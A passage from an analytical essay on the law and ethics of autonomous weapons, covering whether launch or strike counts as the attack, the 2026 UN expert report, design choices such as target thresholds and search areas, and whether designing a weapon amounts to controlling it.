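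The duty to cancel an attack applies when a problem "becomes apparent", but a crew whose weapon sends no data back will notice very few problems. A commander could therefore avoid the duty by choosing a weapon without a data link. The duty to take care in choosing weapons partly prevents this. If a version with a link is available and the enemy is not jamming signals, the commander needs a good reason to use the one without.

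### Does a weapon that mistakes civilians for soldiers break the law?

Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war at Hamburg University of Technology, wrote *Bombs, Bots* partly to defend the view that the launch is the attack. His larger claim is that distinction is a duty of the people who attack, so critics misread it when they argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. A hand grenade cannot tell them apart either, and the law requires only that people use it where they can direct its effects properly. The test for an autonomous weapon is whether it is predictable enough for a particular mission.

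Wood also thinks the task is often easier than critics suppose. Much of the fighting in a war between states is aimed at equipment, and a tank is fairly easy to recognise. Soldiers who want to surrender have to show it clearly, for example by putting down their weapons and raising their hands, and software can learn to recognise this. The law protects the wounded when an attacker should recognise that they are unable to fight. What an attacker should recognise depends on their position, since infantry clearing a trench can see much that a helicopter crew cannot. In a civil war without uniforms, both people and machines must often hold their fire until someone takes part in the fighting. Wood concedes that some ways of taking part, such as acting as a lookout, are hard to detect.

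Wood gives the example of an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, usually work there, and he stipulates that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in an armed autonomous drone. The drone recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. It would shoot the soldiers, but probably also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that using the drone respects distinction, since the attacker would be aiming either weapon at a lawful target, the command centre. Because the drone would kill fewer civilians, he thinks the law would forbid using the bomb instead.

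If these are the only two options, it is hard to disagree that the drone is better, since it kills some of the cleaners and the bomb kills all of them. But the bomb kills a cleaner because she is near the target, while the drone kills her because its software has selected her as a target. If that shot is itself an attack, its object is a civilian, which Article 51 forbids however few people die.

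Wood answers that a drone is not an agent but only "executes processes" on someone's behalf, so the launch is the only act of violence. This shows that the drone cannot break the law, but a person who launches it knowing that it will single out people who hold mops may still have directed violence at them as well as at the building.

The example is also easier because the target is a building. Bombing the command centre would be lawful, so the drone has a lawful alternative to improve on. Suppose instead that the drone searches a residential district for armed men. Bombing the district to kill them would be unlawful, so the drone can't be justified by comparison with a bomb. Whether its use is lawful then depends on how well it can pick out individuals.

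In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC argues that people who use autonomous weapons must be able to anticipate and limit the effects. It does not call all such weapons unlawful, but it finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using them against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. It is concerned about wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also worries that the status of objects can change. For example, an army may use a civilian bus to carry troops and then return it to civilian service before the weapon strikes. The risk is much lower for tanks, warships and other objects that are military by nature.

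This is harder for Wood to answer than the claim that machines cannot recognise soldiers. A bus looks the same whoever is on board, so better object recognition doesn't help much. Article 52 also makes the bus's status depend on the circumstances at the time, which may have changed since launch. Wood could reply that a careful commander would therefore use the weapon only against things that stay military. The ICRC proposes a similar limit but wants it to be a rule, while Wood would leave it to the commander's judgment. They disagree more about targeting people, since Wood thinks armies can lawfully use some autonomous weapons to do so.

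The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, whom Wood lists among the critics, raise a more radical objection. They hold that the law obliges a state to exercise discretion whenever it uses lethal force, and that a state fails to do so if it programs its decisions in advance. On this view, even a weapon that never made a mistake would be unlawful. But many homing missiles and mines that states regard as lawful would seem to be unlawful too, so few governments are likely to accept the argument in full.

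### Which of the principles are already law?

Several of the proposed principles mostly repeat the law. States affirmed in 2019 that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons, and so did the Canberra Working Group. Work's principle that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines follows from the law because its duties bind people. The Canberra group's principle of foreseeability resembles the proportionality rule, which also concerns the harm that attackers should expect. Repeating the law adds no new duty, but it has some value because a commander is more likely to remember a one-page list than a treaty.

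Other principles help people follow the law. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible but does not say how. Training, certification and testing provide methods, as do limits on the area a weapon may search and how long it may run. The Protocol does not specifically require any of these for autonomous weapons, but a commander could hardly comply without some of them. A commander who has no idea how often the weapon mistakes lorries for launchers cannot estimate the expected civilian harm. Limits on area and time help keep that estimate valid.

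A third group of principles goes beyond the law. Lucas would require armed forces to expose their own people to as little risk as possible, and Galliott and colleagues want weapons to let soldiers flourish. The law of armed conflict requires neither, and it does not require a general power to stop a weapon at any step, which some supporters of meaningful human control demand. Lucas's duty to use machines that comply with the law better than people do is a borderline case. Wood derives a similar duty from the duty of precaution, but it applies only to commanders who already have such a machine available, and the Protocol does not oblige a state to buy one.

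Work's fifth and sixth principles let a weapon finish an attack alone, and whether they are consistent with the law depends on what counts as an attack. If the attack is the launch, the principles restate the law. If every strike is an attack, they permit people to break the law. On a reading between these two, the weapon may finish alone, but anyone who learns that something is wrong still has a legal duty to stop the attack if they can.

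### What states agreed in September 2026

The UN's group of governmental experts on these weapons adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. The convention under which it meets has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. The report contains elements of a possible international instrument and leaves open whether that instrument would be binding. When the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it the following week, he listed its main contents, as the United Nations transcript records:

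- a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems
- an affirmation that the law of armed conflict applies, with related prohibitions
- a requirement of control and human judgment, to ensure that people comply with the law
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life
- measures on responsibility and accountability

The description is close to the American definition. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's last formal sitting before adoption, the chair explained that whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. He also said that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, which is much the same as its meaning in US policy. The description would therefore cover LOCAAS, whose users would have chosen only a type of target.

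The part of the report on control and human judgment was among the most disputed. In March the US delegation reportedly opposed the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead. According to the ICRC, the July draft required "human judgement and control". After the report was adopted, the US delegation praised its paragraphs on "control and human judgment". The new word order may be a compromise, because read literally it requires only the judgment to be human. France still took the report to confirm that humans exercise control over these systems.

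States also left room for control before the strike. In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked delegations whether people could exercise judgment and control indirectly, such as before the weapon selects a target. After the adoption, Italy's delegate said that the report recognises control exercised "directly or indirectly". Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Governments that regard the launch as the attack can accept this wording, as can those that want someone to watch every strike, so the report seems to leave the launch-or-strike question open. The American delegate said that states still had to work out how existing rules apply to the use of these weapons.

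The group reached consensus partly by deleting or weakening text. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that on 3 September the chair explained that he had removed a whole paragraph because some states rejected the word "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties they already had. He also changed a passage that would have ensured that people understand a weapon's use and effects, so that it ensured only that people can understand them. This matters because a commander can launch an understandable weapon without having understood it.

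Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply judgment and control, and France regretted the absence of limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. The word "must" is also weaker than it looks, because Türkiye accepted it only as a reference to duties each state already has and denied that this meant recognising the passages as settled customary law.

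### Should new rules be binding?

The report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. The conference gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), but acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

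Most states seem to want binding rules. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. Anews reports that more than 95 countries expressed support for a treaty during the conference, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

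The United States bases its case on existing law. In September its delegation argued that states should clarify how this law applies to the weapons and which measures help people comply with it, with separate subgroups for legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell one another how they implement their duties. Technology and military practice are changing quickly, and the delegation thought such exchanges would build confidence and keep the experts up to date. Some work of this kind is under way, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists workshops at which delegates applied the law to realistic scenarios. Russia says more bluntly that it sees no convincing reason for extra restrictions. It expects the weapons to reduce harm and wants each state to choose its own forms of control.

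Supporters of a treaty think that existing law leaves too much to each user. The ICRC would add two rules to the experts' text, one banning autonomous weapons that target people and the other restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature. The first rule would make Wood's drone in the command centre illegal, even where it would kill fewer civilians than a bomb. LOCAAS could satisfy both because it targets missile launchers, which are military by nature, but its users would still have to show that they could predict its effects. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals will acquire weapons that target people, and the law of armed conflict does not govern ordinary policing.

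Austria argues for clarity, warning that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, adds that states should act before the weapons become entrenched in military practice. This worry is reasonable, since armed forces will be reluctant to give up a weapon they have built their plans around.

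The American delegation is right that states have not yet worked out how the law applies, and the launch-or-strike question is a good example. But this is also a reason to negotiate, because voluntary exchanges would reveal that two armies answer the question differently without obliging either to change. A ban on targeting people would also be easier to apply than a requirement of judgment, because an investigator with access to the weapon could check its target profile. The ban would have a drawback, however, where the lawful alternative really is a bomb.

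If the experts fail to agree by 2028, supporters could take the negotiations to the General Assembly, which does not need consensus. India, South Africa and South Korea have warned against splitting the talks between several forums. A treaty made there could include the ICRC's two rules, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia probably would not join.

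## Decisions made when the weapon is designed

A commander who launches a weapon that searches for targets relies on choices that designers made months or years earlier, and this will remain true whatever rules states agree on by 2028. Designers choose the target profile and how closely an object must match it, how far and how long the weapon can search, what it does when it loses contact, what its operator sees, and how it is tested. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers most of these choices and is meant to make failures that lead to unintended engagements rarer and less harmful. But it doesn't set maximum error rates, so designers still have a lot of freedom.

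### What the weapon treats as a target

A narrow target profile might describe a single model of missile launcher with its missile raised, while a broad one might describe any long vehicle with a hot engine. The broad profile matches more launchers, including unrecorded models, but also more civilian vehicles. The narrow profile excludes most of those vehicles, but an enemy who learns what it contains can evade it, perhaps by keeping the missile lowered until just before launch.

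The CAPTOR mine's profile worked well partly because of where the mine lay. Its sonar ignored surface ships and listened for one type of acoustic signature. Work adds that there were no civilian objects at that depth, and that friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and avoided them. Designers can seldom count on such favorable conditions on land.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, a philosophical defence of autonomous weapons, Simpson and Müller (2015) proposed a target profile for the war in Syria. The weapons would patrol areas where Islamic State was known to operate, and would attack only pick-up trucks with a heavy machine gun or anti-aircraft gun mounted on the back. This seems riskier than they acknowledge. A pick-up carrying pipes or drilling gear could look similar from above. Other armed groups in Syria also drove the same kind of vehicle, so a profile that describes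 what a vehicle looks like may not show whose it is.

If a profile is too broad, the weapon will tend to hit the same kind of civilian object repeatedly. If it is too narrow, weapons run out of fuel without attacking, while missile launchers in the area they searched keep firing. People are less likely to see the second failure as a moral one, although those missiles may kill civilians elsewhere.

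### How sure the weapon has to be

The designer also decides how high an object's match score must be before the weapon attacks. A higher threshold means fewer wrong strikes and more missed targets.

The following example and its numbers are invented. An area holds 4 missile launchers and 100 civilian trucks. There are enough loitering munitions to attack every vehicle they identify as a launcher, and they encounter each vehicle once. At the designer's first setting, the weapons recognise a launcher 90% of the time and mistake a truck for a launcher 1% of the time. On average they will hit 3.6 launchers and 1.0 truck, so about 22% of their strikes will be wrong. This share is much higher than the 1% error rate because there are 25 trucks for every launcher. The table adds a busier area and a stricter setting.

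| Setting | Trucks in the area | Launchers hit | Trucks hit | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 100 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 400 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 53% |
| 70% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 100 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 3% |
| 70% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 400 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 12.5% |

If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate, *L* the number of launchers and *T* the number of trucks, the share of wrong strikes is *fT* / (*dL* + *fT*). The designer sets *d* and *f*, and the user chooses the area, which largely determines *T*, so neither alone determines the harm. A commander cannot work out how many strikes will go wrong from a manufacturer's claim of 99% accuracy on trucks, even if the claim is true.

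The stricter setting misses 0.8 more launchers on average. In the quieter area, it saves 0.9 trucks in return, or roughly one truck for each extra launcher that survives. A surviving launcher can fire a missile at a city, so some commanders would reasonably prefer the looser setting there. In the busier area, the stricter setting saves 4.5 trucks for each extra launcher that survives, so the case for it is much stronger.

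The best threshold therefore depends on traffic that the designer cannot foresee. Users could set the threshold before each mission, which would make them part-designers of the weapon. They know the area better than the manufacturer does, but they are under pressure to destroy launchers. A sensible compromise might be for the designer to fix a minimum that users can raise but not lower.

The score can also be misleading. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, gives the example of a ground robot whose sensor reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck. That figure measures only how well the object fits what the software has learned. It may be a good guide in ordinary light and familiar surroundings, but the sensor might report the same 95% when the enemy has put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels, or when fog makes every vehicle look like a truck. Raising the threshold would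 not help much against a decoy, because its makers built it to score well. Armed forces can discover the problem by comparing the scores with what the weapons actually hit, which requires keeping records of both.

### How far and how long it may search

The truck example helps explain why Pentagon leaders never fielded LOCAAS despite its good tests, and why larger search areas and longer missions worried them most. Suppose the 100 trucks are spread evenly over the 62 square miles LOCAAS could search, a circle with a radius of about 4.4 miles. Doubling the radius quadruples the area to 248 square miles, which contains 400 trucks but still only four launchers. With the same software, the share of wrong strikes rises from 22% to 53%.

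Longer searches have a similar effect, because the weapons scan the same vehicles again. If they scanned each vehicle three times, with independent errors each time, they would hit nearly all four launchers but also about three trucks, and 43% of the strikes would be wrong. The real increase would probably be smaller, since a truck that doesn't look like a launcher on the first pass probably won't on the third.

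But targets move, and a weapon with a small search area may find nothing. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s and never used in combat, flew to where the enemy ship was likely to be. If the ship wasn't there, the missile searched the area that the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. This was a principled way to set the search area, but it would be hard to apply to launchers on land. A launcher driving at 30 miles an hour covers 4.4 miles in about nine minutes, so it could be anywhere in the 62-square-mile circle by then, and anywhere in the larger one after eighteen minutes.

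A designer could also let the weapon's fuel supply be the only limit on its search. LOCAAS could search a larger area when its targets were closer, because it had more fuel left on arrival. But the amount of fuel left doesn't depend on how many civilians are in the area. If a limit is too loose, the records will probably show mistaken strikes late in the search, or far from where intelligence had placed the target.

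The directive requires a weapon to stop or request input if it cannot finish within the intended time and area. A commander therefore needs a definite time and area in mind, which is a further reason to state them in the order.

Designers can also limit the kind of place where a weapon works by itself. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO give the example of Goalkeeper, a naval system that shoots down missiles. Crews use its autonomous mode only in open waters and against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. The researchers would similarly allow armed ground robots on open battlefields but not in towns. They add that some weapons would not be morally acceptable in any setting, which amounts to a ban on them.

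### When contact fails, and what the operator sees

A weapon with a data link may lose it at any time, and the designer must decide what the weapon does then. If it continues its attack, nobody can call it off if a convoy of refugees arrives, but if it aborts, the enemy can defeat it with a cheap jammer.

When communications fail or degrade, the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle to engage targets that an authorised operator had already selected, but not to select and engage others. Jamming therefore cannot turn it into an autonomous weapon. The directive has no equivalent rule for autonomous weapons, because they select their own targets even when the link works. If designers choose badly how a weapon responds to losing its link, the weapons would start hitting things that no operator picked, or whole batches would stop working, when jamming begins.

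The directive also requires a display that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Deciding how much to show is harder. Showing everything lets operators catch more errors, but will bore them if the weapon searches empty sea for days and overwhelm them if it acts in seconds.

For slow systems, Devitt suggests a log that condenses uneventful time and alerts people when something changes or is ambiguous. She describes the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel that crosses the ocean by itself and switches to remote control when a person is needed to avoid a collision. But the designers of such a log must decide in advance what counts as uneventful, and operators may never see what it leaves out. Devitt also discusses showing uncertainty as a range instead of a single number. A range shows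 commanders how strong the evidence is, but it can delay their decisions because people dislike ambiguity.

In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, while the ship's commanders were dealing with threats from aircraft and gunboats near a civilian air route. Work blames mental overload and argues that software that combined the data better might have prevented the disaster. He may be right, but the *Vincennes* already had Aegis, then among the most advanced air defence systems in the world, so more automation does not guarantee that a crew will understand the situation better. Bad displays are typically discovered when investigators find that the system held the right information but the crew acted on something else.

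### What testing can show

The directive requires people to check a weapon's hardware and software, test it in realistic conditions, including against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures, and test it again after later changes. When the Department of Defense announced the 2023 text, it said that a weapon must have demonstrated "appropriate performance, capability, reliability, effectiveness, and suitability under realistic conditions". Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, in addition to the legal review.

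None of this sets a standard for how well a weapon must be designed and tested. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US president and Congress, judged that people could use autonomous weapons lawfully if a human authorised their use and the weapons were "properly designed and tested". Coffey (2021), in *Ethics*, a student paper by a US Army officer, complained that the commission's 747-page report never explained what "properly" meant. He looked to ethics for the answer and wanted everyone from engineers to senior leaders to study it. Studying ethics might improve their judgment, but testers would still need a numerical standard.

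The choice of error limit matters because stricter limits take more testing to verify. To be 95% confident that a weapon mistakes fewer than 1% of trucks for launchers, testers would have to show it about 300 trucks without an error. For a limit of 0.1%, they would need about 3,000. They would also have to repeat the test for each new kind of surroundings.

Testing also takes time, and soldiers may die while they wait for a weapon. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, signed a memo to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and officials will grant interim approval when tests point to low or manageable risk. The military services cannot repeat a safety review of the same system for the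 same use unless a material change creates new risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the department issued a corrected copy in November.

This seems defensible for weapons that target drones, many of which are not autonomous anyway. It would be more dangerous for weapons that search for vehicles. In the truck example, the important change is in the traffic, so a reviewer who looked only for changes to the weapon would see no reason to review it again. Another review would depend largely on whether reviewers treated a busier area as a new use.

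AI now writes some of the code that people test. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes department rules that took effect in September 2026. Developers stay fully accountable for code that AI writes, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record which models and significant datasets they used. An investigator could later trace a faulty function to a person who approved it, although that person may not have understood the code.

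Poor testing becomes apparent when a weapon performs well on the range but worse in the field. Somebody may have died by then, which is a good reason to begin with missions in which an error would do little harm.

### Building human intent into the weapon

Designers can also try to build the users' wishes into the weapon, so that it follows them when the users aren't watching. Van Diggelen and colleagues would do this by designing the whole team of people and machines. Their rule is that people make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy. A machine may only carry out moral decisions that people have already made.

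People can make such decisions beforehand, which the researchers call prior control, or while events unfold, which they call real-time control. Prior control gives people time to think but less information about the situation, while real-time control gives them that information but perhaps only seconds to use it. The researchers recommend making as many decisions as possible beforehand and keeping real-time control for last-minute adjustments.

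They turn this into reusable patterns for dividing up the work, with a surveillance drone as one example. In one pattern, a person decides before the flight that the drone must not fly low over civilians, and the drone follows that rule. In another, the drone flies by itself until a person watching sees civilians and takes over. In a more ambitious pattern, software recognises that a situation is morally sensitive and passes it to a person to decide. A weapon built this way might detect people standing near a launcher and refer the decision to its operator, which LOCAAS could not have done without a data link.

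It is hard to say when a machine is only carrying out a decision. The researchers think a guided torpedo clearly is. They are less sure about a mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's sound, or an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat, and they leave such cases to expert judgement. The false alarms in the truck example are also uncertain cases, because a person decided to attack launchers but the weapon classified this particular truck as one.

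The researchers also tested an early design with eight soldiers. The soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion, working with a dog-shaped robot on a search and rescue mission. Some said control mattered to them, but not if it meant approving many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. The trial was small, the robot was unarmed, and a feeling of control is weak evidence of actual control. Still, some soldiers' reluctance to approve many actions is a practical reason to decide more beforehand.

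In Devitt's method, people make nearly all the decisions beforehand. She borrows the method from medicine, where patients write advance care directives about the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. In an advance control directive, a commander would state what a weapon may and may not do while nobody can intervene. The commander would first work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. The simulation would slow a fast weapon so that people could examine each decision, and speed up a slow one so that they stayed alert.

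Devitt lists nine things the directive might contain, including the weapon's capabilities and weak points, the terrain and weather it can cope with, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. The directive would also separate the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised. In the field, the weapon would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive, act within the agreed limits and keep a record for later review.

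Devitt expects commanders' attitudes to risk to change what the weapons do, so the same weapon could behave quite differently under two commanders. This is the clearest case of a user who partly designs the weapon. Van Diggelen and colleagues also count the choice of training examples as a form of prior control. Whether any of this amounts to control over a particular strike is a separate question.

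The medical precedent is not very encouraging. Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations are deep enough to cover the possibilities. She also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan in phases nearly led British forces to disaster. She replies that designers can restrict a weapon to functions that people can plan for, and that a weapon won't change its mind about the agreement.

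That consistency is an advantage only if the commander foresaw the situation. When nothing in the directive fits, a weapon that follows it anyway may do something its commander would have hated. None of Devitt's nine headings expressly covers this case, and a directive should probably require the weapon to hold its fire when it arises. Some surprises are also easy to plan for. In the truck example, the commander could order the weapons to abandon the search if they met more than, say, 150 trucks. They could follow that rule without a data link, and it would guard against the error that made the busier area so dangerous.

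### How much error to tolerate

Even a weapon that follows its directive will sometimes hit the wrong thing. Simpson and Müller argue that society has to decide how often this may happen, as it does for other engineered systems. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and floods, and an official checks that they did. Nobody demands a bridge that could survive any flood, because the money would do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller think public authorities should set a tolerated error level for autonomous weapons and license a weapon only after thorough testing. Engineers would have to build to that level, and commanders would have to stay within the conditions on which the level was based.

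One objection is that the only acceptable level of risk is zero. A country that sends machines to war protects its own soldiers, while civilians on the other side bear the risk of malfunctions without having agreed to it. Simpson and Müller compare this to the world of *The Wind in the Willows* if only toads had cars. The other animals would gain nothing from the cars, so somebody would be to blame whenever one hit a pedestrian.

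They answer that civilians in a war are already at risk from human soldiers. Villagers who live below a dam may drown if it collapses, but they still benefit from the dam if floods would have been more likely to drown them without it. An autonomous weapon can likewise be acceptable if it lowers the danger to civilians, even though it lowers the danger to its owner's soldiers much more.

Simpson and Müller think it matters that each group gains. Suppose that 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 of them can be expected to die. One policy cuts the expected deaths to 11 but makes the risk five times as high for a million people, which sacrifices them for the others. Another policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, for 10 expected deaths. This second policy is unequal but leaves everyone safer, and Simpson and Müller think a good autonomous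 weapon would resemble it.

They conclude that the tolerated level must keep the risk to civilians lower than it would be from an all-human force and as low as technology allows. The stricter condition sets the level.

Comparing the weapon with human soldiers is reasonable but difficult. Work cites an analysis of more than 1,000 incidents in Afghanistan in which civilians were harmed. In about half of them, the person who decided to attack had mistaken civilians for a lawful target, which suggests that human judgment leaves plenty of room for improvement. But the analysis covers only incidents in which civilians were harmed, so it doesn't show how often soldiers looked at civilians and correctly held their fire. That information is also needed to compare soldiers with a weapon that has a 1% false alarm rate.

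Tests on a range also cannot show whether a weapon meets the first condition, because Simpson and Müller count the risk from all the operations of a force that includes the weapons. If cheap weapons lead commanders to launch many more searches, the risk to civilians could rise even though each search is safer than before. Regulators would also have to collect results over many missions, because a single wrong strike does not show that a weapon exceeds the risk level, just as one patient's hallucinations do not show that a malaria drug is too dangerous to sell.

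The government that sets the level would also usually have a conflict of interest, because the weapon protects its own soldiers and the civilians at risk cannot vote there. Simpson and Müller want international organisations to hold badly governed states to account, but well-governed states have the same incentive to set a lenient level for their own weapons.

If someone set a level, it would have to cover where the weapon is used as well as its software. Simpson and Müller mention, only as an illustration, a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. If the same ratio applied to vehicles in the truck example, then in an area with four launchers the stricter setting would be acceptable only with at most 28 trucks (seven per launcher), and the looser setting only with at most three.

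## Does designing a weapon count as controlling it?

Designers determine much of what an autonomous weapon will hit. This seems to support Deveraux's claim that people are "always in control" because they design these weapons, task them, and choose when and where to use them. Once active, a weapon may strike without further approval, but he thinks its independence depends entirely on the limits its operator has set. In his view, people debating these weapons focus too much on the last moments of a strike and overlook earlier human decisions.

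This could mean any of three things:

- Humans caused what the weapon did.
- Humans are responsible for what it did.
- Humans controlled what it did.

Deveraux moves from control to responsibility within a few lines, but a person can be responsible for something he did not control. Suppose a man lets a badly trained dog off its lead in a playground, and it bites a child. He helped cause the bite by bringing the dog, and he is responsible for it because he should have known better. But he did not control the dog, and people will blame him for that failure. If he had kept the dog on a lead that looked sound but snapped because of a hidden flaw, he would still have helped cause the bite, but he would hardly be responsible for it.

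Nobody in the debate denies that humans cause what autonomous weapons do. But humans also cause a shell to explode in its own gun, so we can infer little from this about how people should use weapons. The other two claims matter more and need different arguments.

Here, a person controls a weapon to the extent that what it does depends on what they want it to do. Someone can control one feature of an attack but not another. A commander who sent LOCAAS into a kill box would have controlled the area and the type of target, but not which vehicle the weapon hit.

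### Responsible but not in control

There is a good argument for the claim about responsibility. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity, and some philosophers have concluded that nobody might be responsible. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, answers them with a dilemma: either the weapon is a moral agent or it isn't.

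Robillard thinks an autonomous weapon is not an agent, and concludes that there are no killer robots, "just us". If the weapon is not an agent, responsibility falls on the people who made and used it, to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to and could have acted differently. Harm that nobody could have foreseen is an accident, like harm from any other unforeseeable malfunction. If the weapon is an agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, but people might also wrong it by reprogramming it or making it fight for them.

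He compares the weapon to an institution. People agree on a set of procedures for making decisions, and he thinks it makes no moral difference whether software or office workers apply them. On this view, the weapon only carries out decisions that its makers and users have already made. In his longer article, *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he argues that it is incoherent to say a weapon makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. This is too quick, since dogs and small children seem to make decisions without being responsible for them. But these cases don't undermine his main point, because we usually hold the owner or the parent responsible instead.

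The comparison with an institution gives much less support to the view that designers control the weapon. The people who write a benefits office's rules are answerable for them, but the office will still turn away some applicants whom every rule-writer would have wanted to help. Robillard accepts that a weapon's output may not match the intentions of the individuals behind it, and he attributes this to the blind spots in any collective effort. So people can create a decision procedure without controlling its results. Because he allows for genuine accidents, they are not always responsible for the results either.

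Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, accepts the claim about responsibility but rejects the one about control. He agrees that a weapon bound by its programming is not a full moral agent, so people must bear the blame for the harm it does. But when a weapon learns from examples, its choices are several steps removed from those people, and their responsibility does not decrease accordingly. Politicians and officers would be liable for decisions "over which they have no direct input or control". He considers this a reason not to use the weapons, whereas Deveraux thinks keeping humans responsible is part of using them ethically.

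A commander who could have declined to launch an autonomous weapon is usually answerable for what follows, even if nobody controlled the strike itself. Himmelreich, who writes about the kind of control that responsibility requires, limits one of his claims to commanders who have such a choice, where deploying the weapon risks harm and not deploying it does not.

Designers have weaker control because they don't decide on any particular launch. Bellaby gives programmers a smaller share of the responsibility because other people's decisions come between their code and the harm. Programmers always bear some responsibility, since the harm could not have happened without their code.

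### Extending the user's will

Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems* that a person can control a weapon by deciding in advance what it can do, even if nobody can recall or redirect it. He disagrees with groups such as Human Rights Watch and the British organisation Article 36, which want humans to control each attack. He thinks this requirement amounts to a ban, because it would exclude every weapon that runs without supervision, including some missile defences that few people object to.

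People can limit a weapon in several ways before they deploy it. Some limits are physical. A drone that carries one grenade cannot bring down a large building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Users can also choose the time and place. If a weapon confuses tanks with farm machinery, they can send it out at night, when farmers are at home but tanks are still in the field. They can require several sensors to agree before it attacks, or switch off the sensor that detects ground vibration where the soil is too soft for it to work. They can also load a list of markings that identify what it must never strike.

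Wood borrows two terms from Sean Welsh to explain why designing a weapon amounts to controlling it. In the "policy loop", people set the rules that the weapon follows, and in the "firing loop", the weapon applies them. Wood thinks control requires a human only in the policy loop.

Wood therefore distinguishes systems that extend a user's will from systems onto which users offload their will. Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map and sends a weapon that can do it. Each vehicle it hits is one the soldier wanted to hit, so the weapon has extended the soldier's will. Now suppose a person uses software that recommends targets but leaves the final choice to them. If they simply defer to it, the software has replaced their judgment, even though they approve every strike. So Wood thinks a person can have more control over an unsupervised weapon than over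 one whose every shot they approve.

In his view, users control a weapon they launch only if they are competent, which means they know the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and know how to narrow the range of possible results. He also excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

These conditions are sensible, but they mostly concern the user. The soldier knows which square of the map holds the tanks and what else might be there, and a designer usually knows neither. The designer gives the user the means of control. The argument therefore gives good support to Deveraux's claim that people control weapons by tasking them and choosing when and where to use them, but much less to his claim that people control weapons by designing them.

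Wood also requires rather little for control. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun, though not over where the bullets land, and uses that control negligently. This is hard to reconcile with his condition that users must be able to foresee the results. It also makes control less interesting, since people who worry about autonomous weapons mostly want to know who controls what the weapons hit.

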